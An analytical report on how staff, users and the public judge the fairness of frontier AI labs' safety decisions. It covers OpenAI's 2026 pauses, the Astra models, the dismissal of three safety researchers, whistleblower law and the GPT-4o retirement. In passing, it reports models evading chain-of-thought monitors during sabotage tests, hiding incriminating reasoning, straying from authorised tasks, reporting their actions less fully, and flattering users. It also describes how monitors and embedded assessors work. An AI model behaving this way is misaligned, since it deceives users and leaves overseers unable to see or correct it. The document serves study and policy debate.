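| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Partly known | Fairly good | Brief | Unknown |

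OpenAI has said little about whom it consulted. After the July attack, it reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Many teams probably had to describe their work, which is different from being asked whether the pause was a good idea. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI seems to have listened to the researchers who raised concerns during testing, but it is unclear whether it also listened to the team that built the model.

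OpenAI lost money and time through the three restrictive decisions, so it is hard to argue that it acted out of self-interest, though a reputation for caution might have helped as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its conflict of interest was more obvious in the release of GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged its own safeguards and stood to profit from the release.

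OpenAI explained that release unusually well. In OpenAI's own tests, which tried to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports unfavourable results. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of misbehaviour. It could also sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

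A sceptical employee could use this explanation to argue against the decision. Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning. OpenAI answers that Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor in tests, and that monitoring is a second layer of defence. Whether that is enough depends on how far one trusts tests of a model that can hide its reasoning. Giving honest reasons lets experts find this disagreement but does not resolve it.

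The August holds did well on correction because teams could meet OpenAI's standard for lifting them, which was to give a workload the required isolation and monitoring. New Jersey's nursing homes could similarly admit new residents again once they had fixed a problem. OpenAI has not described any such route for GPT-6.1 Astra's developers. It said it would concentrate on making future models safer.

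OpenAI revised some of Astra's health test results after finding a faulty set-up, according to the log attached to the model's system card, or detailed safety report (OpenAI, 2026). The revision corrected the published record without changing the decision, but it gives staff some reason to believe that the company would admit a mistake in a safety test.

### Who lost, and how they reacted

The researchers whose runs stopped lost the most in August. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August it still had a significant number of jobs to move to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, so people working on new capabilities waited longer. They might call that inconsistent, although OpenAI had an obvious reason for it.

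It is hard to tell from the public record how these researchers felt about the halt. OpenAI's posts do not discuss their reactions. In August, Axios and Fortune quoted executives, outside commentators and Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Dalton was presenting the company's work, so his remark is little evidence of how people reacted.

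The pause may have pleased some of the staff. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without it. Several senior people had just left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and Joshua Achiam, who had once led the company's work on mission alignment. Axios did not give their reasons, so their departures neither support nor weaken Freedman's view. If many staff wanted the pause, getting the outcome they wanted would be enough to explain why they accepted it, whether or not the process was fair.

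Product staff were less affected at first because work on customer products continued. The September cancellation affected them much more. It came a month or less before the planned release and one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company could have announced the model. The published accounts focus on the model's failings rather than on how the people who had prepared the launch responded.

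OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and warned customers that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this would hinder some agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems. Those customers had no say in the decision, but OpenAI explained it to them in advance. Investors faced delays just before an expected share offering, but the news reports that noted this timing didn't describe what investors thought of the pause.

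The evidence on whether staff followed the restrictions comes from OpenAI itself, which says it stopped the work, reviewed it and restarted it in stages. Even if nobody broke the restrictions, that would be weak evidence that staff accepted them, because the company controls the computers and could enforce the restrictions without staff agreement.

OpenAI also introduced a smaller kind of pause that might be more informative. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they have to pause the activity. The researchers whose work may be paused therefore help decide, which gives them some decision control as well as voice. If these alarms are common, OpenAI could compare how promptly teams pause their work with how fair they thought the previous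 pause was.

### Does a written rule make a halt easier to accept?

OpenAI wrote the current rule for Critical cyber models in April 2025, more than a year before Astra reached that level, so a researcher whose run stopped could not easily claim that executives invented the rule to end her project. In Doherty and Wolak's study, ambiguity led people to judge a procedure by its result, and a precise rule should also reduce that ambiguity.

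The Astra rule was not very precise. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified security standards suited to that level. But on 7 August, OpenAI halted only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls.

OpenAI can defend this on the grounds that it had not yet found that Astra was Critical, only that it couldn't rule it out, and that it was putting stricter controls in place. A critic could reply that the published framework described controls only for the lower "High" level, so the company was writing the conditions for ending a halt as it went along. Someone whose run was stopped could also complain that the company acted before establishing that the model was over the threshold. The rule is loose enough that people on both sides can believe the company broke it.

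The threshold has similar gaps. OpenAI has to judge what counts as "many" systems and how well protected they must be, and the framework calls for a holistic judgement as well as test scores. Some judgement is unavoidable, since a model might pass a badly designed test. But a rule that leaves more to executives' judgement is less reassuring to people who distrust them.

Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it kept to its authorised task and whether it reported its actions. It could therefore have failed a much simpler rule, that a new model must not be more deceptive than the last one. Such a rule would have been easy to check if OpenAI had announced it in advance. The framework requires only "sufficiently minimal" signs of behaviour such as deception, and the developers can't tell from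 the phrase about not quite meeting the bar how far they missed it.

These decisions are worth comparing because OpenAI had a written rule for the hold on Astra, none for the two-week pause, and only a vague standard for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could ask the affected staff how legitimate each halt was and see whether the rule made any difference. The dangers and losses differed, so the answer would be rough, but it would come from lab staff who had lost something because of the decisions they were judging.

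A written rule probably helps most with people who have no strong view about the model. They can accept that the company agreed to stop at a certain point and has reached it. The rule should do little for an employee who believes it is wrong to build the model at all, because it allows the company to go ahead once the safeguards are good enough.

### When a lab rewrites the rule

OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document again before any model reached the Critical level, but it did not. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When OpenAI released Astra two weeks later, it judged the model by the 2025 definition of Critical.

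OpenAI had reason to revise the framework. Much of it dated from 2023, when the dangers were largely theoretical. It focused on what outsiders might do with a released model, but the July attack came from models that OpenAI was only testing. Leventhal's correctability criterion could apply to bad rules as well as bad decisions.

Earlier changes to OpenAI's safety framework had been mixed. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the 2025 version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that it would deal with the problem through other policies. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, one critic found the new version's structure more sensible and welcomed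 its attention to models misbehaving inside the company, but thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

In 2025, OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to rigorously confirm that the rival had done so, announce the change publicly, find that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

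Anthropic made a similar argument when it weakened its own promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pausing training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, reasoning that if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, "that could result in a world that is less safe". In August, days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic announced that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is voluntary, as are the other two companies' policies.

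Anthropic's argument may be right, but a lab can make it at any time, and the lab that benefits from the change also judges whether its rivals are careless. A promise to pause is most valuable to worried staff when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company is most tempted to withdraw it.

The timing of a rule change should therefore matter a great deal. Suppose a lab has a rule that two failed tests stop a release. If it raises the limit to three after a model has failed twice, staff will conclude that the rule never bound anyone. If it makes the same change between models and explains why, they may disagree but have less reason to suspect a trick. The repeated votes in the Swedish classrooms show how much an open trick can reduce acceptance.

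In the model by Geisler Asmussen and colleagues, resentment grows with what people had expected. If that is right, people who joined Anthropic because of its promise to pause should be angrier about losing that promise than people who joined in March 2026 and never had it. Anthropic could check this by comparing how much the two groups trust its leadership, although people who joined earlier will also differ in other ways, such as how many shares they hold.

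### Staff who fear the next release

Most of OpenAI's decisions that summer were restrictive, but by November employees at the labs were complaining that executives might be too permissive. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Employees who knew what releasing them would mean feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

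Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are not a representative sample. Worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter, and the sources included people outside the companies. The report is good evidence that some people who know the models well have this fear, but it can't be used to estimate whether 5% or 50% of the staff share it.

The staff's complaint is more about neutrality than voice. They doubt that people with so much money at stake will weigh the arguments honestly. They were already debating these questions, so a lack of discussion does not seem to be the problem. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or his designate makes the final decision and also appoints the advisers, and another consultation would not change that.

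The fear remained two months after OpenAI's restraint in September. The restraint may have reduced it, but nobody measured the fear before and after. Or staff may have reasoned that cancelling one upgrade, with GPT-6 Astra already on sale, was a small sacrifice that predicted little about how OpenAI would make a harder choice.

The employees also disagree about what would be safe. Some think researchers can learn to control the new models, and good evidence might reassure these employees. Others want the companies to stop training new models. One proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the labs. Customers would see that as a severe restriction, but employees who think the models are dangerous to build would see it as permission to continue. An Anthropic spokesperson made a related point, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

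OpenAI replied to Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. The word "may" leaves the decision to the executives whom these employees distrust, whereas the promise Anthropic withdrew in February would have bound those executives.

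### Outside assessors inside the labs

If staff doubt that executives are neutral, a lab can bring in outsiders. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes with the company and discussions with employees.

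Both companies limit what the assessors can publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. This is reasonable because a full description of how a model evades its monitors could help someone misuse it. But if a report is delayed until after a release, staff won't have it when they most need it.

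Assessors also depend on the companies for access. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but labs have given it free access to models. The participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose for an earlier assessment, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An assessor who will need a lab's cooperation in the future has some reason to avoid conflict with it, even if she owns no shares.

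More fundamentally, the assessors provide evidence but do not make the decision. Their evidence should help an employee who suspects that the company is hiding bad test results, but it will not help much if she believes the executives have read the results and don't care. Pachocki has gone further and called for the labs' frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies. That would take part of the decision away from people who profit from a release.

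A lab could make better use of its outside assessors by showing their full reports to its own staff before a release, even if the public version has to wait. OpenAI's employees can already request summaries of internal safety tests. With the assessors' unedited findings, they could check whether the company's published reasons match the evidence.

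## Three dismissed OpenAI researchers: fair process and whistleblowing

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, while METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. They say they were doing their jobs, and that the way OpenAI dismissed them has made former colleagues afraid to speak.

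Managers can't act on a danger they don't know about, and the staff who test the models are the most likely to notice one. If those staff stop reporting what they find, a lab's safety decisions will get worse, however fairly it makes them.

### The leak inquiry

The dispute began on 1 September, when The Information reported on a technique behind OpenAI's new Astra model that was said to improve its performance while making its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the story as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Later that month, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details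 of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. It reportedly found that their chats with him used disappearing messages.

OpenAI had reason to worry about its secrets getting out. Weeks earlier, authorities had arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging an OpenAI meeting room. A rival company or a foreign government could learn a lot from the design of a frontier model, even if whoever revealed it meant well.

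The three also had a known position on the story's subject. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes them as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

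The three researchers describe being given different reasons for their dismissals. The table draws on their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), and on their public statements, as reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
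|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

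OpenAI's public account is more general. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company as saying of the researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

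### What each side has shown

In these statements, OpenAI did not name a specific rule, message or document. It may have good reasons, since it would be hard to describe a leaked design without leaking it again, and employers often avoid publishing accusations against former staff. But without these details, outsiders have to rely on the company's word that its investigation was thorough.

The researchers have given far more detail, but it is their own account. In their letter, published two weeks before the reports about Signal, they deny being the source for The Information and say they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. The letter doesn't mention Signal or Greenblatt. They have also said that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages make this hard to prove or disprove. Using them isn't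 evidence of guilt, since many people do so for ordinary privacy, and Ilya Sutskever sent his memo to OpenAI's board in much the same way.

Both accounts could be partly true. Suppose a researcher who is worried about a model discusses it with an expert at an outside safety organisation and reveals a detail that the company's rules protect. It would then be true both that the company dismissed him for breaking a rule and that he lost his job for talking to the organisation. The main question would be how clear the rule was when he spoke. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while the letter says that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". Dated copies of the policies would largely settle this, and OpenAI could show them to its own safety committee without publishing anything secret.

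It is also unclear whether the three were whistleblowers. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, and none of the reasons the three give for their dismissal involves reporting wrongdoing. If their account is right, OpenAI dismissed them for authorised work and an accident with an inbox. It may have punished them for being open, even though they had not reported any wrongdoing.

Some of the dismissed researchers' strongest defenders have an interest in the matter. Koch and two co-authors write in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. They disclose that they help AI whistleblowers speak out, so a prominent case of retaliation would support their work. They are right about the timing. Altman praised the idea of giving evaluators employee-like access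 on 12 September, and OpenAI's president signed a White House accord on outside evaluation two days before the dismissals. But the leak inquiry had begun in the meantime, so the timing also fits OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI has a larger interest, since a finding that it had punished safety staff would damage its reputation with regulators, recruits and investors.

### How the dismissals looked to colleagues

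By the researchers' account, the process was poor whether or not they were guilty. Korbak says OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal only verbally, and then a security guard took his badge and walked him out. A company that suspects a leak has good grounds to cut off access at once, but it can still put its reasons in writing.

The letter also mentions rumours that the three had shared a board-level memo. They write that OpenAI never put this to them, "so we have had no chance to respond". If the memo influenced the decision, not letting them respond was a serious failure of voice, but OpenAI has not said that it did. The three did at least meet with the security team in September, though it isn't clear whether the team told them then what it suspected.

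The researchers say that former colleagues are now afraid to work in ways that were normal a month earlier. Wang described the message to staff as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". This is plausible because most employees saw none of the evidence. As fairness heuristic theory would predict, they probably judged the company by the sudden exit and vague statement they did see. OpenAI had also dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputed, so some staff may have seen a pattern.

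The evidence for the effect is still weak. The three probably hear most from colleagues who sympathise with them, and they too have an interest in how the public sees their dismissal. OpenAI's staff were willing to speak up before the dismissals, and 394 of them had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. In November, people at OpenAI and Anthropic were still telling reporters that they feared their companies' unreleased models. That could mean the dismissals frightened few people, or that frightened people were going to the press instead of their managers. OpenAI could find out by comparing how many concerns staff raised internally, and how many of those were anonymous, in the months before and after October.

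The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November the company named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

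In that episode, staff raised their concerns with the right people. A lab whose employees feel free to speak up can still have an accident if its executives are too rushed to act on those concerns.

### What makes people report

The best experimental support for a link between fair process and reporting comes from a study of accountants. In *The Influence of Organizational Justice on Accountant Whistleblowing*, Seifert, Sweeney and colleagues (2010) gave 447 internal auditors and management accountants a description of fraud in a company's accounts. They varied how fair the company's whistleblowing procedure was, how well managers treated the person who came forward, and how fair the outcome was. Each kind of fairness raised participants' estimates of how likely an accountant at the company was to report the fraud internally.

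Because the researchers varied fairness themselves, a participant's general trust in authority can't explain this result. But the participants were judging a story and had nothing to lose, and the fraud in it was plainly illegal. A researcher at an AI lab more often has a worrying test result that colleagues interpret differently, and may doubt whether there is anything to report.

What people say they would do is a poor guide to whether they would actually blow the whistle. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to the intention to blow the whistle than to actually doing it. The workplace meta-analyses found a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour. A lab that improved its own procedures would therefore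 probably see a smaller effect than Seifert and colleagues found.

*The Power of Moral Concerns in Predicting Whistleblowing Decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) examined actual reports of wrongdoing, using a 2010 Merit Systems Protection Board survey of about 42,000 US federal employees. Moral concerns helped predict who had reported wrongdoing, even after the researchers accounted for organisational and situational factors. Only about 11% of the employees had recently seen wrongdoing, so the evidence on actual reporting comes from a few thousand people. They were also describing their own past conduct, and someone who had reported a colleague may have emphasised the moral reasons afterwards.

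The agency's analysis of the survey, *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), is more encouraging for a lab. Employees said they cared more about whether a report might save lives than about punishment or reward, and more about whether the agency would act on the report than about how it might react to them. They still had some reason to be afraid, since about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats of them.

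These findings suggest that a polite hearing and a promise of protection are not enough to get staff to report dangers. A lab would probably get more reports by showing staff what earlier reports had changed. The findings also suggest that moral conviction may make people more willing to report, so the employees who find it hardest to accept a release could be the most likely to warn the lab about it.

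In experiments that Waytz, Dungan and Young published in 2013, people who had written a short essay on the value of fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than people who had written about loyalty. If fair treatment makes employees more loyal, as the group-value model predicts, they may be more willing to raise a problem with a manager but less willing to embarrass the company by telling anyone else.

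### Do internal reports fix anything?

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch tested whether companies benefit when employees report problems. They obtained more than a million internal reports from a firm that runs hotlines for listed American companies. Companies whose employees used the system more had fewer problems later. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements.

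A likely explanation is that managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before anybody sues. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, in which case the reports would do little to prevent lawsuits. The study adjusted for differences among companies but could not assign hotlines at random. Most hotline reports also concern ordinary problems that a company can deal with cheaply, such as a bullying supervisor, while fixing a flaw in a frontier model may mean giving up a release worth billions of dollars.

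### Two predictions about fair process

Fair process should raise internal reporting, because employees expect a proper hearing and less retaliation. It may also lower external reporting, either because the lab fixes the problem or because employees trust the lab enough to keep waiting for a fix it never makes.

The evidence for the first prediction is moderate and mostly concerns intentions, while the evidence for the second is indirect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays for tips about financial fraud, reported in 2017 that almost 83% of the insiders it had rewarded had first raised their concerns inside the company. If most people report to outsiders only after internal reporting fails, fewer should do so when a company responds well. But these insiders' tips had succeeded, and the commission's rules encourage reporting internally first, so the figure may be lower among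 whistleblowers in general.

The invented numbers below show why a fall in external reports is hard to interpret. In each column, employees notice 100 hazards.

| Hazards (invented) | Unfair process | Fair process, managers act | Fair process, managers rarely act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported internally | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Fixed | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Not fixed | 80 | 40 | 90 |
| Share of unfixed hazards reported outside | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
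| Reported outside | 20 | 4 | 9 |
| Neither fixed nor known outside | 60 | 36 | 81 |

The number of hazards that are neither fixed nor known outside the lab falls to 36 in one fair lab and rises to 81 in the other. External reports fall in both, from 20 to 4 in the first and from 20 to 9 in the second, so a regulator who saw only those reports would conclude that both labs had become safer. Counting internal reports would not help, since both labs receive 70. The regulator needs to know how many hazards each lab fixed, and someone independent of management has to check that number.

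A fall in external reporting is good when managers solve the problem promptly and let the person who raised it see the result. For example, if an evaluator finds that a safety test measures the wrong thing and the lab replaces it within a week, a public dispute would have added nothing and might have done harm by revealing how to fool the test.

It is dangerous when fixing the problem would cost the lab a great deal and leaving it unfixed would mostly harm outsiders. Executives then have a reason to delay, and a considerate manager can keep an employee waiting longer than a rude one could. An employee who has seen her lab deal honestly with ten small problems can reasonably expect the same with the eleventh, even if it is the first that would delay a launch. Folger's frustration effect may eventually lead her to take the problem outside the lab, but only after she has realised that nothing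 is happening.

A lab could reduce this risk by promising that any serious safety report it has not resolved within 30 days will go automatically to an outside body. The employee would not have to decide when to stop trusting her managers, and taking the report outside the lab would not be disloyal.

### Reporting channels and the law

The law matters because the dangers that worry AI researchers are often legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those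 laws protect people who report illegal acts. (Koch is also one of the critics of the October dismissals, so these are not independent voices.)

Labs' own whistleblowing policies can cover dangers that break no law. In its Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, OpenAI promised not to retaliate and provided a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. When the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, compared the leading companies in mid-2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's 2024 safety framework let staff anonymously report suspected breaches of the framework. Such channels can help show that a company has broken its own rules, but they are less useful to an employee who thinks the rules are too weak. The company also decides for itself whether it has broken its promise not to retaliate.

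California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, goes further. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities, even if they break no law, pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk.

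The act defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. A frontier model must threaten to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as expert help with making biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Harm to children from a chatbot could be serious and widespread without meeting SB 53's definition. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections.

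SB 53 also turns some criteria of fair process into legal duties. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who reports that her lab has ignored its framework is reporting a breach of the act. The duty to follow the framework gives labs a reason to keep it vague, since they could more easily breach a precise commitment.

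Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a similar federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. In August 2026, federal protections were still only proposals. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

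In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and they can go to the authorities without reporting to their employer first. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. The directive doesn't protect people who report a danger that involves no breach of law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk can itself be a breach.

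| | Status | Whom it protects | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' own policies | Voluntary, and they differ between labs | Usually staff | Yes, if the danger breaches the lab's own rules |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Yes, if it could be catastrophic |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, which Congress had not passed by August 2026 | Employees and contractors | Yes, if it is substantial and specific |
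| EU directive, as applied to the AI Act | In force since August 2026 | Employees, contractors and others | Not directly, but neglecting a serious risk may be a breach |

SB 53 would probably not have protected the three researchers for the contacts that OpenAI reportedly objected to. It covers reports to officials and to people inside the company, but not conversations with METR, Greenblatt or a journalist. One reason for this limit is that officials have to protect secrets, while outside researchers may not have to. But officials may lack the expertise to judge whether a model's reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, which METR's staff do professionally.

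A lab could close much of that gap itself by stating in advance that any employee may report a danger to its embedded assessors, and what the employee may show them. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI for something similar, a clear account of how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A written rule would also protect the company, because an employee who ignored it could not later say the policy was unclear.

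## Restrictions on frontier AI: whether the public accepts them

People outside an AI lab have less say in its safety decisions than its staff do, and the decisions affect them in different ways. Users can lose a model they rely on. Pollsters ask citizens whether they would support a pause in AI development, but many citizens would hardly notice a pause. People who want stricter limits than the labs have adopted see a decision go against them whenever a lab releases a model they think is unsafe.

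### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

GPT-4o became the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Admirers of the older model protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, but restored the model only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second withdrawal, which it did not reverse.

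| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None, according to users | 15 days |
| OpenAI's explanation | GPT-5 was its most advanced model | Only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, and newer models had gained its warmth |
| Result | OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers | GPT-4o left ChatGPT, except that business and education customers kept it in custom chatbots until 3 April |

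OpenAI presented the retirement as a product decision, so it is an imperfect example of a safety restriction, though safety was part of the background. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, recounts that OpenAI had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". From September 2025, users also knew that ChatGPT could override their choice of model in the middle of an emotional conversation.

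Some of OpenAI's conduct was disrespectful to people who thought of GPT-4o as a friend. At the GPT-5 launch, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. A member of OpenAI's technical staff later posted that the model was "insufficiently aligned" and wrote, "I hope it dies soon".

### Did users object to the process or the loss?

Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the February retirement, for which OpenAI gave notice and reasons. If poor process had caused the anger, that retirement should have provoked less of it. The finding counts against the idea that notice and an explanation are enough.

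However, the two withdrawals differed in other ways. By February, the protesters had had six months to organise and had already won once, and this time the loss looked final. The two weeks' notice also gave them time to campaign. The number of posts doesn't measure how many people were upset, since only 6,270 accounts wrote them, about ten each. If OpenAI's figure of 0.1% counts free users, who could not select GPT-4o, it understates how popular the model was among people who could.

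Wu also sorted the posts by why users wanted to keep GPT-4o and what they demanded. The table shows the six main reasons and six of the demands. A post could contain more than one of each.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason | Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and emotional connection | 37% | OpenAI should explain itself, respond and take responsibility | 46% |
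| The way the model talked | 31% | Keep or restore GPT-4o | 42% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | Stop interfering with the model's behaviour | 21% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% | Let users choose their model | 20% |
| The wider public interest | 25% | Fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% | Compensation or other redress | 1% |

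The reasons users gave are mostly about what they lost, while their demands are more about how OpenAI behaved. Perhaps users cared about both, or they may have been grieving and complained about the process because that was easier to defend in public, as some of the OpenAI staff who signed the 2023 letter may have done. The counts are rough because Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the retired model, to sort the posts, and had so far checked only the reasons, on a sample of 200.

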